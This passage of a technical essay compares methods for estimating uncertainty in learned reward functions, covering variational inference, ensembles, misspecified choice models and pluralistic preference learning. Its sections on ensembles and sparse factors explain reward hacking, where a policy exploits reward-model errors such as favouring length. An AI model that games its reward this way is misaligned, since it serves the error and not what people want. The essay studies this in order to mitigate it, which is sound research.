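Bajgar and colleagues compared the two variational methods with ValueWalk on 100 random 64-square gridworlds. Each reward came from a Gaussian with mean −1 and standard deviation 3. The learner received five demonstrations of at most five steps each from a simulated expert that followed the Boltzmann model with β = 2. It also received the correct prior and β. ValueWalk supplied 5,000 samples from the posterior. For Chan and van der Schaar's method, the researchers used the λ whose results had been closest to the sampled posterior on ten other gridworlds.

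| | ValueWalk | Q-based method | Chan and van der Schaar's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Expert's action probability inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Log density at the true reward (higher is better) | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Wasserstein distance from the sampled rewards | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance from ValueWalk's predicted actions, from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

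The older method is badly overconfident, while the Q-based method is almost perfectly calibrated on single rewards. Both methods started from reverse KL, so reverse KL does not always produce a narrow posterior. Which quantities the model treats as uncertain can matter more than the direction of the divergence.

Some of this success was easy to achieve, though, because the demonstrations visited at most 25 of the 64 squares and the prior was correct. A learner that ignored the demonstrations would also have had 90% coverage. Its log density would have averaged about −2.52 per square, close to the sampled posterior's −2.43 and far above the older method's −7.57.

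The policies are a better test of whether the methods learned anything useful. In the next table, 0 is the return of random behaviour and 100 is the best possible return under the true reward. A "cautious" policy maximises its average return over the worst tenth of the reward functions in its own method's posterior. The last column gives the same average under ValueWalk's posterior.

| Method | Policy | Return under the true reward | Return in the worst tenth |
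|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | Ordinary | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk | Cautious | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| Q-based method | Ordinary | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| Q-based method | Cautious | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| Chan and van der Schaar's method | Ordinary | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| Chan and van der Schaar's method | Cautious | 36.7 | 14.0 |

The Q-based method comes close to ValueWalk on ordinary returns but falls behind in the worst tenth. Aiming for caution raised its worst-tenth return by only 0.7, well within the margin of error, and lowered its average return. Bajgar and colleagues take the shortfall as a sign that its posterior is less accurate in the tails than at the mean. Checking the 90% intervals could not reveal this, because each interval covers a single reward, while a policy's return is the sum of many rewards whose errors may be correlated.

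The experiment does not settle the argument about KL direction either, because the two methods differ in several ways, including the correlations and the form of the likelihood. Bajgar and colleagues also found in a small example that the posterior stays fairly close to a Gaussian when the prior is Gaussian. This is an easy case for reverse KL because the approximating family nearly contains the posterior. A direct test would fit the same family to the same comparisons in both directions, using a posterior with two distant peaks where different actions are best. It would measure coverage for differences in reward between options as well as for single rewards.

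Larger problems have no sampled posterior to compare with. Bajgar and colleagues trained their method on two Atari games from the screen image alone. It scored 19.7 on Pong, against 20.0 for a strong method that keeps a single estimate of Q, and 701 against 740 on Space Invaders. It also gave much more probability to held-out expert moves. The method can therefore run at this scale, but its calibration there is unknown. The larger version also needs a hand-set weight on the KL term, which the gridworld version did not.

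### Choosing the next demonstration

If a posterior is accurate enough to act on, it should also be useful for choosing what to ask next. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that picks the square where an expert starts the next demonstration. They found the uncertainty estimates from Chan and van der Schaar's method "unreliable for the purposes of active learning", though they gave no figures. They used PolicyWalk and ValueWalk instead.

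The figures come from the paper that introduced the 2026 method. In the gridworlds, each learner could request up to 30 demonstrations, selected for the highest expected information about the reward. The Q-based method learned almost as well as ValueWalk, but Chan and van der Schaar's method stopped improving after about ten requests. In active learning, an overconfident fit therefore also keeps the system from collecting the data that would correct the error.

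Even an exact posterior can lead to useless questions if the system measures the wrong kind of uncertainty. An earlier method sent the expert wherever the expert's actions were hardest to predict. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a map with a jail square that no one can leave. The choice of action there makes no difference, so the expert chooses at random, and the method kept asking about the jail without learning anything. The two methods they proposed, which measure information about rewards or about the learner's mistakes, found the best policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials.

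The opposite mistake is to stop asking the expert because the size of the loss is already known. Suppose a default action is worth 0, and of two other actions one is worth 50 and the other −100, but the learner has no evidence about which is which. Each has an expected value of −25, so the learner picks the default and loses 50 compared with the best action, whichever that is. A learner that asks only when this loss is uncertain would not consult the expert, even though one demonstration could show which action is worth 50. Bajgar and colleagues avoid the problem by tracking the possible loss relative to each alternative action separately.

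They also prove that, if the expert follows the Boltzmann model, a learner using their rule will eventually have a policy that is probably close to the best. The guarantee is loose. For a 100-square gridworld with the settings from one of their experiments, their formula gives an upper limit of roughly nine trillion demonstrations, while a variant of the rule that focuses on the squares the learner is likely to visit needed about 50.

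### Uncertainty in part of a language model

Sampling the exact posterior over the weights of a large language model is infeasible, so researchers usually put a distribution over a small part of the reward model, or over one of its outputs, and keep a single estimate of everything else. If most of the uncertainty lies in the part with a single estimate, the fitted distribution will be too narrow however well it describes the rest, as Chan and van der Schaar's method shows.

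One inexpensive option is the Laplace approximation, which researchers applied in 2024 to the low-rank adapters of reward models. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that developers train while leaving the original model unchanged. The Laplace approximation works as follows:

1. Train the weights to a peak of the posterior.
2. Measure how sharply the log posterior curves there.
3. Use a Gaussian centred on the peak, with the inverse of that curvature as its covariance matrix.

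The Laplace approximation minimises neither KL divergence, because it uses only the posterior's shape near its peak. In the earlier example with a prior of N(0, 100) on a reward gap d, a single comparison gives a posterior with mean 7.9 and a long right tail. The Laplace Gaussian is centred at the posterior's peak, 3.4, and has a variance of 24, which makes it narrower than either KL fit. It understates the spread of d but overstates the doubt about its sign, giving a 24% chance that the person really prefers the rejected option when the exact posterior gives 5.5%.

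### Weights on the KL term

Several recent methods use the evidence lower bound but multiply its KL term by a number η, usually below 1, because the resulting model performs better. This changes the target of the fit:

E_q[log P(D | w)] − η KL(q||prior) = constant − η KL(q||p_η), where p_η(w) ∝ prior(w) × P(D | w)^(1/η)

With η = 0.1, the fit approximates the posterior that would result if every comparison had occurred ten times. For a reward gap with prior variance 1 and ten measurements, each with noise variance 1, the correct posterior variance is about 0.09, but the target's variance is about 0.01. The target is therefore overconfident, and a forward-KL fit to it would reproduce that overconfidence.

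*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* describes a model for which we can work out the effect exactly. The model reads a few example comparisons that illustrate someone's preferences, then judges a new pair of responses. It outputs a Beta distribution, a flexible family on the numbers from 0 to 1, for the probability z that the person prefers the first response. The mean of this distribution is the usual Bradley–Terry probability, and a separate output controls how concentrated it is. The loss for a pair whose first response was preferred is

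−E_q[log z] + (λ/N) KL(q||uniform)

where N is the number of example comparisons. If each pair could have its own freely chosen Beta distribution, the best one would be Beta(1 + N/λ, 1). Bayes' rule with a uniform prior and one recorded answer gives Beta(2, 1), with mean 0.67. With λ = 0.1, the value the researchers chose for most tests, and N = 8, the loss instead favours Beta(81, 1), with mean 0.99. It treats one answer as if people had given it 80 times.

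In practice, a network has to treat similar pairs alike, which reduces this effect. If people prefer the first response in 80% of the pairs that the network can't distinguish, the best distribution is Beta(65, 17). Its mean of 0.79 is a sensible prediction, but its standard deviation is 0.04 whether the 80% comes from ten pairs or ten thousand, because λ and N determine it. The Beta family contains the exact minimiser here, so reversing the KL direction in a fit to the same weighted posterior would give the same distribution.

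The paper's measure of calibration differs from coverage. The researchers reversed a share of the example comparisons, from none to all, and checked whether the model reversed its judgement on the same share of new pairs. The average gap between the two shares was 0.099 with 8 examples and 0.076 with 64, smaller than for an ordinary language model acting as judge. However, a model that always followed the majority of the examples would have an average gap of about 0.18, even though doing so may be the best guess if the minority are mistakes. The test also checks only which response the model prefers, so it does not measure whether the concentration of the Beta distribution is right.

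Regularisation did help by this measure. On a safety dataset with 32 examples, the average gap was 0.26 for a plain Bradley–Terry version and 0.25 for the Beta version without the KL term, so putting a distribution on the output brought almost no benefit by itself. Adding the KL term, which pulls the distribution towards the prior, reduced the gap to 0.14 with a fixed weight and to 0.10 with the weight divided by N.

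The researchers then used the model as a reward for training a small language model in mathematics. The trained model solved 53.8% of 500 problems, compared with 51.4% after training with an ordinary reward model and 50.4% with a program that checked the answers. The lead over the ordinary reward model is only 12 problems, and with λ = 0.5 the figure was 50.2%. The reward was the model's score for a response multiplied by its confidence, a formula the researchers call a heuristic. Low confidence therefore moves every reward towards zero, lowering positive scores and raising negative ones. Because comparisons between responses don't determine where zero lies, it is somewhat arbitrary which responses benefit from low confidence.

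### Sparse factors and reward hacking

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, aim at a different problem. Reward hacking happens when a policy scores well by exploiting errors in the reward model, for example by writing longer answers because the reward model has learned to favour length. Their model computes the reward as

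R(x) = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θₖΦₖ

Each θ measures how strongly a response shows some factor, and each Φ is the importance of that factor across all responses. Neither can be negative, and the priors favour values near zero, so only a few factors count for any one response. The method fits a distribution over both by maximising an evidence lower bound with a weight η on its KL terms.

The distribution over Φ comes closest to a belief about what people want, since Φ has the same role as w. However, the language model that supplies the factors is still a single estimate. If no factor represents whether an answer is honest, uncertainty about the importance of the other factors cannot make up for the omission. Because negative values are not allowed, a taxi built this way also could not learn that hard braking is bad, only that smoothness is good, and only if it had a factor for smoothness.

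Duan and colleagues report that the model substantially reduces reward hacking and performs better on unfamiliar data. They attribute much of this to the sparse factors, because sparsity makes the model less likely to rely on incidental features such as length. A model with sparse factors but no representation of uncertainty might therefore achieve part of the same gain, so a reduction in reward hacking is not in itself evidence that the posterior is well calibrated.

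### Ensembles that agree and are wrong

Many developers estimate uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much they disagree. This method needs no prior or approximating family, though Duan and colleagues note that training and running several large models takes a lot of computation and memory.

The trouble is that the models may share their mistakes. Write the estimate of model k as

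Rₖ = R + b + eₖ

where R is the true reward, b is an error common to all the models and eₖ is an error particular to one of them. The disagreement between models measures the size of the eₖ and is unaffected by b. If b typically has a size of 3 and each eₖ a size of 1, five models will disagree by about 1, while their average is typically wrong by about 3. Adding more models makes the average steadier but doesn't make it more accurate than b allows. A policy trained with a penalty for disagreement is then free to exploit b, because every model gives the same inflated reward.

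The two-feature taxi example shows how such a shared error can arise. The comparisons provide no information about w₁ + w₂, so training leaves each model's sum unchanged. If all the models start from the same weights, they make the same prediction about whether the premium ride is worth its price, and the ensemble shows no uncertainty even though the comparisons don't settle the question. If their starting weights are drawn independently from the prior, the variance of w₁ + w₂ across a large ensemble is 2.0, the correct value.

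The answer in the second case is correct only because the reward is linear and the starting weights match the prior. Ensembles of reward models built on language models usually start from the same pretrained network, so they are closer to the first case. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), cited in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Training each model on a different sample of the comparisons makes the models differ more, but it cannot reveal an error that runs through all the data. It also cannot reveal a wrong assumption about how people choose, because every model normally uses the same Bradley–Terry formula.

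## Wrong models of choice and people who disagree

Even a q that matches the posterior exactly can be overconfident, because the posterior depends on a model of how people choose. If that model is wrong, more data can put nearly all of the posterior's probability on a reward function that doesn't describe anyone's values. A q that fits this posterior well will also put nearly all of its probability there, whether it was fitted with forward or reverse KL.

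### Where a posterior settles when its model is wrong

Write P₀ for the true distribution of people's answers and P_w for the distribution that the model predicts under weights w. After n independent answers, the law of large numbers gives, for any two candidates w and w′,

log(p(w) / p(w′)) ≈ n × [KL(P₀||P_w′) − KL(P₀||P_w)]

plus a term from the prior that does not grow with n. If the predictions of w are closer to the truth by 0.01 nats, the odds in its favour are about 22,000 to 1 after 1,000 answers. The odds depend only on which candidate is closer, so they can be this high even when both are wrong.

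In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) proved that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to a set of values. If the model is correct, the set contains only the true value. If it is incorrect, the set may contain several, and the posterior need not settle into a fixed distribution over them.

For example, suppose passengers choose equally often between two routes, but the taxi's model allows only two reward gaps, d = 1 and d = −1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each choice of the first route adds 1 to the log odds for d = 1, and each choice of the second subtracts 1. After 10,000 choices, the two counts typically differ by around 100, so the odds are typically around e¹⁰⁰ to 1 for one of the candidates. In about 96% of such datasets, the posterior gives one candidate more than 99% probability, although both are equally far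 from the truth.

*The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2012) shows that, for smooth models with a single closest value w*, the posterior approaches a Gaussian centred on the maximum-likelihood estimate, and both converge on w* with more data. But the Gaussian's width depends on the assumed model, while the estimate's variation from one dataset to the next depends on the true distribution. In the paper's example, the model assumes observations with variance 1, but the true variance is σ². If σ is 3, a 95% credible interval contains the true mean only 49% of the time. If σ is well below 1, the interval is needlessly wide.

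A taxi company's model also becomes overconfident if it treats repeated answers from the same passenger as independent. Suppose 100 passengers each answer one question 100 times, always the same way, and about 60 of them prefer music to silence. The model treats these as 10,000 independent answers and gives the log odds a standard deviation of 0.02 instead of 0.2. Its 95% intervals would contain the population's true log odds only about 16% of the time.

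Wang and Blei (2019) prove in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification* that the variational posterior, like the exact posterior, centres on the value whose predictions have the lowest KL divergence from the truth. Training with reverse KL on real data helped in Mittal and colleagues' test with a wrong model. It can bring q closer to the exact posterior, but it does not change that posterior.

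### Ten thousand answers from a divided population

Now suppose 10,000 different passengers each answer once. Of these, 60% prefer music and 40% prefer silence, and everyone answers according to their preference. The company fits a single Bradley–Terry reward gap d. Its best value is

d = log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

and the posterior standard deviation is about 1 / √(10,000 × 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.02. The posterior is therefore nearly certain that "the passenger" has a mild liking for music, and it gives the opposite a probability of less than one in 10⁸⁰. Perhaps every real passenger has a strong feeling one way or the other. Forward and reverse KL give the same Gaussian here, so covering the posterior means covering values between about 0.36 and 0.45.

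The model accurately predicts that the next randomly chosen passenger will prefer music with a probability close to 60%. The problem arises when the taxi uses d as the reward of an individual passenger. If passengers who like music gain 2 from it and the others lose 2, asking a new passenger is worth 0.8. Under the fitted posterior, asking is worth almost nothing, because that posterior leaves almost no uncertainty about the passenger's reward.

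The fitted gap of 0.405 is close to the average gain of 0.4 only by coincidence. If the passengers who like music gained only 1 and the others lost 5, their answers would be the same and the fit would still be 0.405, but the average would be −1.4. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove more generally that when comparisons depend on something the learner can't observe, such as who is answering, even unlimited comparisons cannot always identify the ranking of options by average reward.

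They also show that if people compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks options by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average probability of being preferred to the others. Adding a third option to the taxi example shows how this ranking differs from majority preference. Suppose 60% of passengers rank music first, a podcast second and silence last, while 40% rank the podcast first, silence second and music last.

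| Option | Average probability of being preferred | Fitted reward, with music at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Podcast | 0.7 | 0.31 |
| Music | 0.6 | 0 |
| Silence | 0.2 | −1.24 |

The podcast gets the highest reward, although 60% of passengers prefer music to it. With 10,000 comparisons of each pair, the posterior standard deviation of the reward gap between the podcast and music is about 0.018, so their order is practically certain under the posterior. The posterior also predicts that only 42% of passengers prefer music to the podcast. More comparisons won't correct that error, because no single set of Bradley–Terry rewards can match all three pairs. The podcast may still be a sensible choice for a taxi that has to play the same thing to everyone, since nobody ranks it last, but that is a judgement about fairness, which the company has made without noticing.

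Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions, where most users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students, so training on their comparisons teaches the chatbot to mention it less. The change is slightly convenient for most users but seriously harms the few who need the money. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that a rule giving full weight to strong feelings could be dangerous if it catered to the people with the most extreme preferences.

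### Doubt about one person and variety among people

The two-humped music distribution, with 60% of its probability near 2 and 40% near −2, can describe either the taxi's belief about one passenger whose answer it has lost or how preferences vary among all the passengers in a city. Both give the same probabilities for a passenger about whom the taxi knows nothing else, but data changes them differently.

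Uncertainty about one person's preferences should shrink as that person answers questions. If passengers follow the Bradley–Terry model with gaps of 2 and −2, a single answer in favour of music raises the probability that this passenger likes it from 0.6 to 0.92, and three such answers raise it to 0.998. More answers from more passengers should make the estimate of the 60/40 split between the two groups more precise without reducing the variety it represents.

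If each passenger answers only once, you can't tell from the record whether their preferences differ, even with 10,000 passengers. A 60/40 split between music and silence could come from a divided population or from passengers who all mildly prefer music and answer a little randomly. Asking each passenger twice can distinguish the two. If everyone had the same mild preference and made independent slips, 48% of passengers would contradict themselves, whereas nobody would in a divided population that answered reliably. If six passengers said "music" twice and four said "silence" twice, the odds in favour of a divided population over a uniform one would rise by a factor of more than 800.

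Several methods in preference learning output a distribution over rewards, which can represent either doubt about the reward or disagreement between people, and the two are easy to confuse. *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) models doubt. Some items in a dataset appear in few comparisons, so the method fits a Beta distribution to the probability that each item beats an average one. Its two parameters act as counts of favourable and unfavourable votes. With a uniform prior, six votes to four give a standard deviation of 0.14, and 6,000 votes to 4,000 give 0.005. The smaller value correctly shows that there is less doubt about the vote share, but if it is read as a measure of disagreement, a large population split 60 to 40 appears to agree.

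### Distributional preference learning

Siththaranjan and colleagues' own method, distributional preference learning, is about variety. For each option a, the simpler version outputs a mean μ_a and a variance σ_a². It then treats a comparison as if someone had drawn one value for each option and chosen the higher:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. A second version replaces the Gaussian with probabilities for a fixed list of reward values. Siththaranjan and colleagues are explicit that the spread does not represent uncertainty from limited data, and that it need not vanish even with infinite data.

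For the 60/40 population, the formula requires only that the gap in means be 0.253 times the combined standard deviation. A gap of 0.253 with a combined variance of 1 fits as well as a gap of 2.53 with a variance of 100. The method can detect variety only by looking across many options, some of which produce less consistent comparisons than others. In a synthetic test, the options were numbers from 0 to 1. Everyone agreed on the value of options below 0.8, while the value of the higher ones depended on a hidden coin toss. The fitted variances were high for the options above 0.8, as they should be. However, the method would also count one person's random slips as variety, since these too make comparisons inconsistent.

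Siththaranjan and colleagues tested their method on language models, using a public dataset in which some raters had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The reward model's input did not include which instruction a rater had received. They measured r², the share of the variation in rewards that the visible text explains. For the Gaussian version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but 0.53 on the two combined, so the method detected the conflict.

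They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, and counted how often each model scored the harmful response above a safe one.

| Reward model | Training data | Preferred the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
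| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Gaussian version, using the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian version, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed-list version, using the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed-list version, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

In the cautious rows, a response's score is the reward it has only a 1% chance of falling below. Learning a distribution and using its mean did slightly worse than the standard model, so the whole improvement came from the cautious rule, which penalises disagreement. That rule suits cases where one group of raters has spotted a danger. If it were used to choose the music in a taxi, any minority larger than 1% could veto everything it disliked.

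### Variational preference learning

A description of the whole population does not tell the taxi which kind of passenger it has picked up. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give each person a hidden vector z. An encoder network reads several of that person's comparisons and outputs a Gaussian q(z) with its own mean and variance. A decoder network then computes a reward R(x, z) for each option x. Training maximises

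E_q[log P(answers | z)] − η KL(q||prior)

where the prior is a standard Gaussian and η is a weight. This is the usual reverse-KL objective when η is 1.

The method separates the two meanings in principle. The prior over z, passed through the decoder, describes the variety of people. The Gaussian q(z) describes the remaining uncertainty about one person, and should narrow as that person answers more questions. A Gaussian prior can represent a divided population if the decoder is flexible. For example, a decoder that gives music a reward of 2 when z is above −0.25, and −2 otherwise, turns a standard Gaussian into the 60/40 split. If the company had fitted a Gaussian directly to the reward, reverse KL would have dropped one of the two humps.

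Poddar and colleagues tested this on simulated users. In one dataset, each user judged responses by either helpfulness or honesty, and a small language model using the new method predicted 75% of their choices. A plain Bradley–Terry model and distributional preference learning each predicted about 50%, no better than guessing. With four types of user, the new method predicted 61% and the other two 53%. In a robot task, choosing questions by how much they would reveal about z halved the number needed for the same performance. The researchers removed comparisons on which all the users in the language experiments agreed, which makes the method's advantage look larger than it would be in ordinary use. They also acknowledge that no large, realistic dataset of diverse users' preferences existed yet.

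### When the hidden vector stops mattering

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this method often fails by posterior collapse. The encoder outputs the same q(z), close to the prior, for every person, and the decoder learns to ignore z, so everyone gets the same reward function. Kim and Kim attribute the collapse to the difficulty of compressing noisy text preferences into z, and to decoders that can predict most choices from the text alone.

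The paper measures collapse by the share of z's dimensions that vary between users. The figures below are for an eight-billion-parameter language model, and "swap-guided" is its remedy for collapse. A plain Bradley–Terry model scored 62.6% with two types of user and 57.4% with four.

| Types of user | Weight η | Variational method: accuracy | Active dimensions | Swap-guided method: accuracy | Active dimensions |
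|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 62.5% | 0% | 63.6% | 92% |
| Two | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 62.7% | 91% | 63.7% | 97% |
| Two | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 62.5% | 91% | 63.4% | 90% |
| Four | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 57.3% | 0% | 61.9% | 94% |
| Four | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 57.1% | 0% | 62.2% | 96% |
| Four | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 57.2% | 0% | 62.5% | 86% |

With four types of user, the original method collapsed at every setting and did no better than the plain model. With two types, it also did no better, even when 91% of the dimensions were active, so an active z is not necessarily useful. These results look much worse than those of Poddar and colleagues, probably because the test pairs differ. In the earlier study, the plain model scored about 50% on two types of user.

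Collapse matters for the argument about KL direction because a collapsed q matches the exact posterior. Once the decoder ignores z, a person's answers carry no information about z, so the exact posterior over z is the prior, and both divergences are zero. q is then as broad as the prior, but every z gives the same reward function. Anyone who judged the system's caution by the width of q would wrongly conclude that it was uncertain about the reward.

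The swap-guided method creates a reversed copy of each user by flipping all of that user's choices. Kim and Kim had noticed that when training succeeds, the encoder's means for the user and the reversed copy have opposite signs, while the variances are similar. They add a loss that encourages this pattern, a more flexible q, and a decoder that adjusts how much z influences its output. None of their runs collapsed, and the method required little extra computation.

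Two papers from October 2026 report related problems. *VISTA* (2026), which infers a person's values from a few survey answers, calls collapse a known limitation and adopts the swap-guided loss. It tunes for the difference between using a person's own vector and using a shuffled one, which tests for collapse directly, since the difference would then be zero. It also refines each person's mean for 100 steps and predicts from that single refined vector, which discards the uncertainty about the person that q was supposed to represent. In *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), the encoder produced invalid numbers instead of means in two simulated robot environments, a numerical failure that may have a different cause.

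Even without collapse, it's doubtful that q(z) measures uncertainty correctly. The tiny weights on the KL term have the same effect as repeating the evidence. If the first term is an average over eight answers, a weight of 3 × 10⁻⁶ is equivalent to counting each answer about 40,000 times. The main tests measured accuracy and active dimensions, neither of which would show that q was far too narrow.

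### Mistakes that look like preferences

Asking people the same question twice distinguishes variety among people from random mistakes, but it can't distinguish a preference from a mistake that someone makes every time. This problem is different from the milder one of having data from too few kinds of situation.

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, trained reward models on 52,326 simulated comparisons for each of three robot tasks. The models predicted between 93% and 98% of new comparisons correctly, but robots trained on them did badly. They succeeded 60% of the time in a feeding task and 1% of the time in a scratching task, compared with 99% and 97% for robots trained on the true reward. In nearly all the feeding examples, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the model learned to reward a smaller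 signed distance to the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head. A few examples with the spoon behind the head would probably have helped, but more comparisons of the same kind would not have.

No new situation helps with the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe. They call the process that turns a person's reward function R into behaviour a planner, g. It contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour g(R), and even complete knowledge of that behaviour leaves many pairs open:

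- a rational planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that ignores rewards and simply produces this behaviour, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that always picks the worst option, with the first reward function reversed.

If a planner g and a reward function R explain a person's behaviour, so do −g and −R, where −g is the planner that treats every reward function as its opposite. A passenger who always chooses the smooth ride may be choosing what they like, or may hate smooth rides and consistently choose what they hate. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, they add that for any policy the system follows, there is a reward function under which its loss is at least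 half the worst possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple explanations, the usual scientific way to deal with this kind of freedom, fails here. Turning (g, R) into (−g, −R) takes only a few extra symbols, so a simplicity prior barely separates them. The crude pairs in the list are simpler than any realistic account of human biases, because they only need to describe the behaviour. If a realistic account needs 100 more bits, a prior that halves with each bit gives it odds of about one in 10³⁰ against a crude one. The result depends on the language used to measure simplicity, and Armstrong and Mindermann can only argue that it holds for reasonable languages. Critics reply that, by the same reasoning, physicists could not separate laws of nature from initial conditions, yet a preference for simplicity seems to work well enough there.

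Mass covering doesn't help when R and −R are equally probable. A fit that covers both gives every option an average reward of zero, so the system has no reason to prefer any of them. A fit that keeps only one has an even chance of making the system do the opposite of what the person wants. Asking the person doesn't help either, because the answer comes from the same planner. A passenger who likes music and answers sensibly says "yes", and so does one who hates it and answers perversely. Deferring to people therefore helps only if their answers at least roughly reflect what they want.

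The Bradley–Terry model assumes that no one chooses perversely, since it gives perverse choosers zero probability. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative, and think any method of learning values needs some. The forum post *What is ambitious value learning?* and its comments discuss one candidate, the assumption that anything people do may be mistaken except what they say about how they want their lives to go, though even its defenders grant that people can be wrong about that too.

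### What the prior leaves out

A reward function with a prior probability of zero also has a posterior probability of zero, whatever people say, as with the positive price weight in the camera study. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) proves that, for large samples, the posterior concentrates near the points in the prior's support that are closest to the true distribution.

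If the posterior p gives some reward functions zero probability, neither divergence corrects the omission. Forward KL does not favor a q that covers them, and reverse KL is infinite if q does. A Gaussian fitted by forward KL will usually give them some probability anyway, because a Gaussian is positive everywhere. But that amount depends on the Gaussian's shape and isn't evidence of whether the excluded reward functions are plausible.

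### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is a richer model of choice, with several types of person, an unknown reliability for each, or explicit biases. It can remove the false certainty of the 60/40 example if the company records who gave each answer and asks people more than once. It also needs more computation and more data, and each new kind of error it includes is another way to attribute a choice to error when that choice conflicts with the inferred values. A richer model can still be wrong. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) shows that the credible regions of a misspecified model with both individual and population levels can be overconfident or too conservative, depending on the truth.

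Another approach keeps the simple model but discounts the data. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power α below 1, which is equivalent to putting a weight of 1/α on the KL term in the evidence lower bound. For the 100 passengers who each answered 100 times, α = 0.01 is exactly right because it counts each person once and restores the standard deviation of 0.2. Choosing α is harder when nobody knows how the model is wrong, and *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) compares several ways to choose it. When the model has more than one weight, a single α often can't be right, because it scales every variance by the same factor while the errors may differ between directions.

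Tempering widens the posterior but does not change the value it concentrates around. With 10,000 different passengers, α = 0.01 still centres the posterior near 0.405, and with a million passengers the standard deviation falls back to 0.02. Making the posterior as wide as the real differences between passengers would require an α of about 0.0001, which is equivalent to discarding all but one of the 10,000 answers. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) derives large-sample limits for tempered posteriors and their factorised Gaussian fits, which also concentrate around the closest value in the model. Work on repairing misspecified posteriors often aims only to measure uncertainty about that value. *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023) defines a region as well calibrated if it contains the closest value at the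 stated rate, which does not help if that value describes none of the passengers.

A designer could instead keep the probability of every reward function above some minimum, however strongly the data seem to exclude it. If a passenger either gains 2 or loses 2 from music, and the minimum for each possibility is 1%, then asking is worth 0.02 even when the taxi is 99% sure of the gain, so the taxi always has some reason to ask.

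One objection raised in forum discussion of the idea is that the system must keep making mistakes it has ample evidence to recognise. In repeated choice problems, a learner's total loss grows in proportion to time if it never lets the frequency of a bad option approach zero. A taxi that plays music on 1% of rides for a passenger who certainly hates it loses 0.02 per ride on average, or 200 over 10,000 rides. If the taxi instead maximises expected reward, the probability floor matters mainly when the stakes are high. If a discredited reward function with a probability of 1% put the harm of an action above 99, the taxi would refuse that action every time the choice came up, even though it benefits the passenger by 1.

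A floor also protects only the reward functions that someone thought to list. A thousand candidates with a minimum of 0.1% each would use up all the probability and leave nothing for the evidence to change. With continuous weights, the nearest equivalent is to mix the posterior with a fixed broad distribution, for example 99% posterior and 1% fixed, and the protection each reward function gets then depends on the shape of the fixed distribution. One version of the proposal avoids the permanent losses by using the floor only to judge how bad a mistake would be and leaving it out of the system's decisions, but then the floor no longer makes those decisions more cautious.
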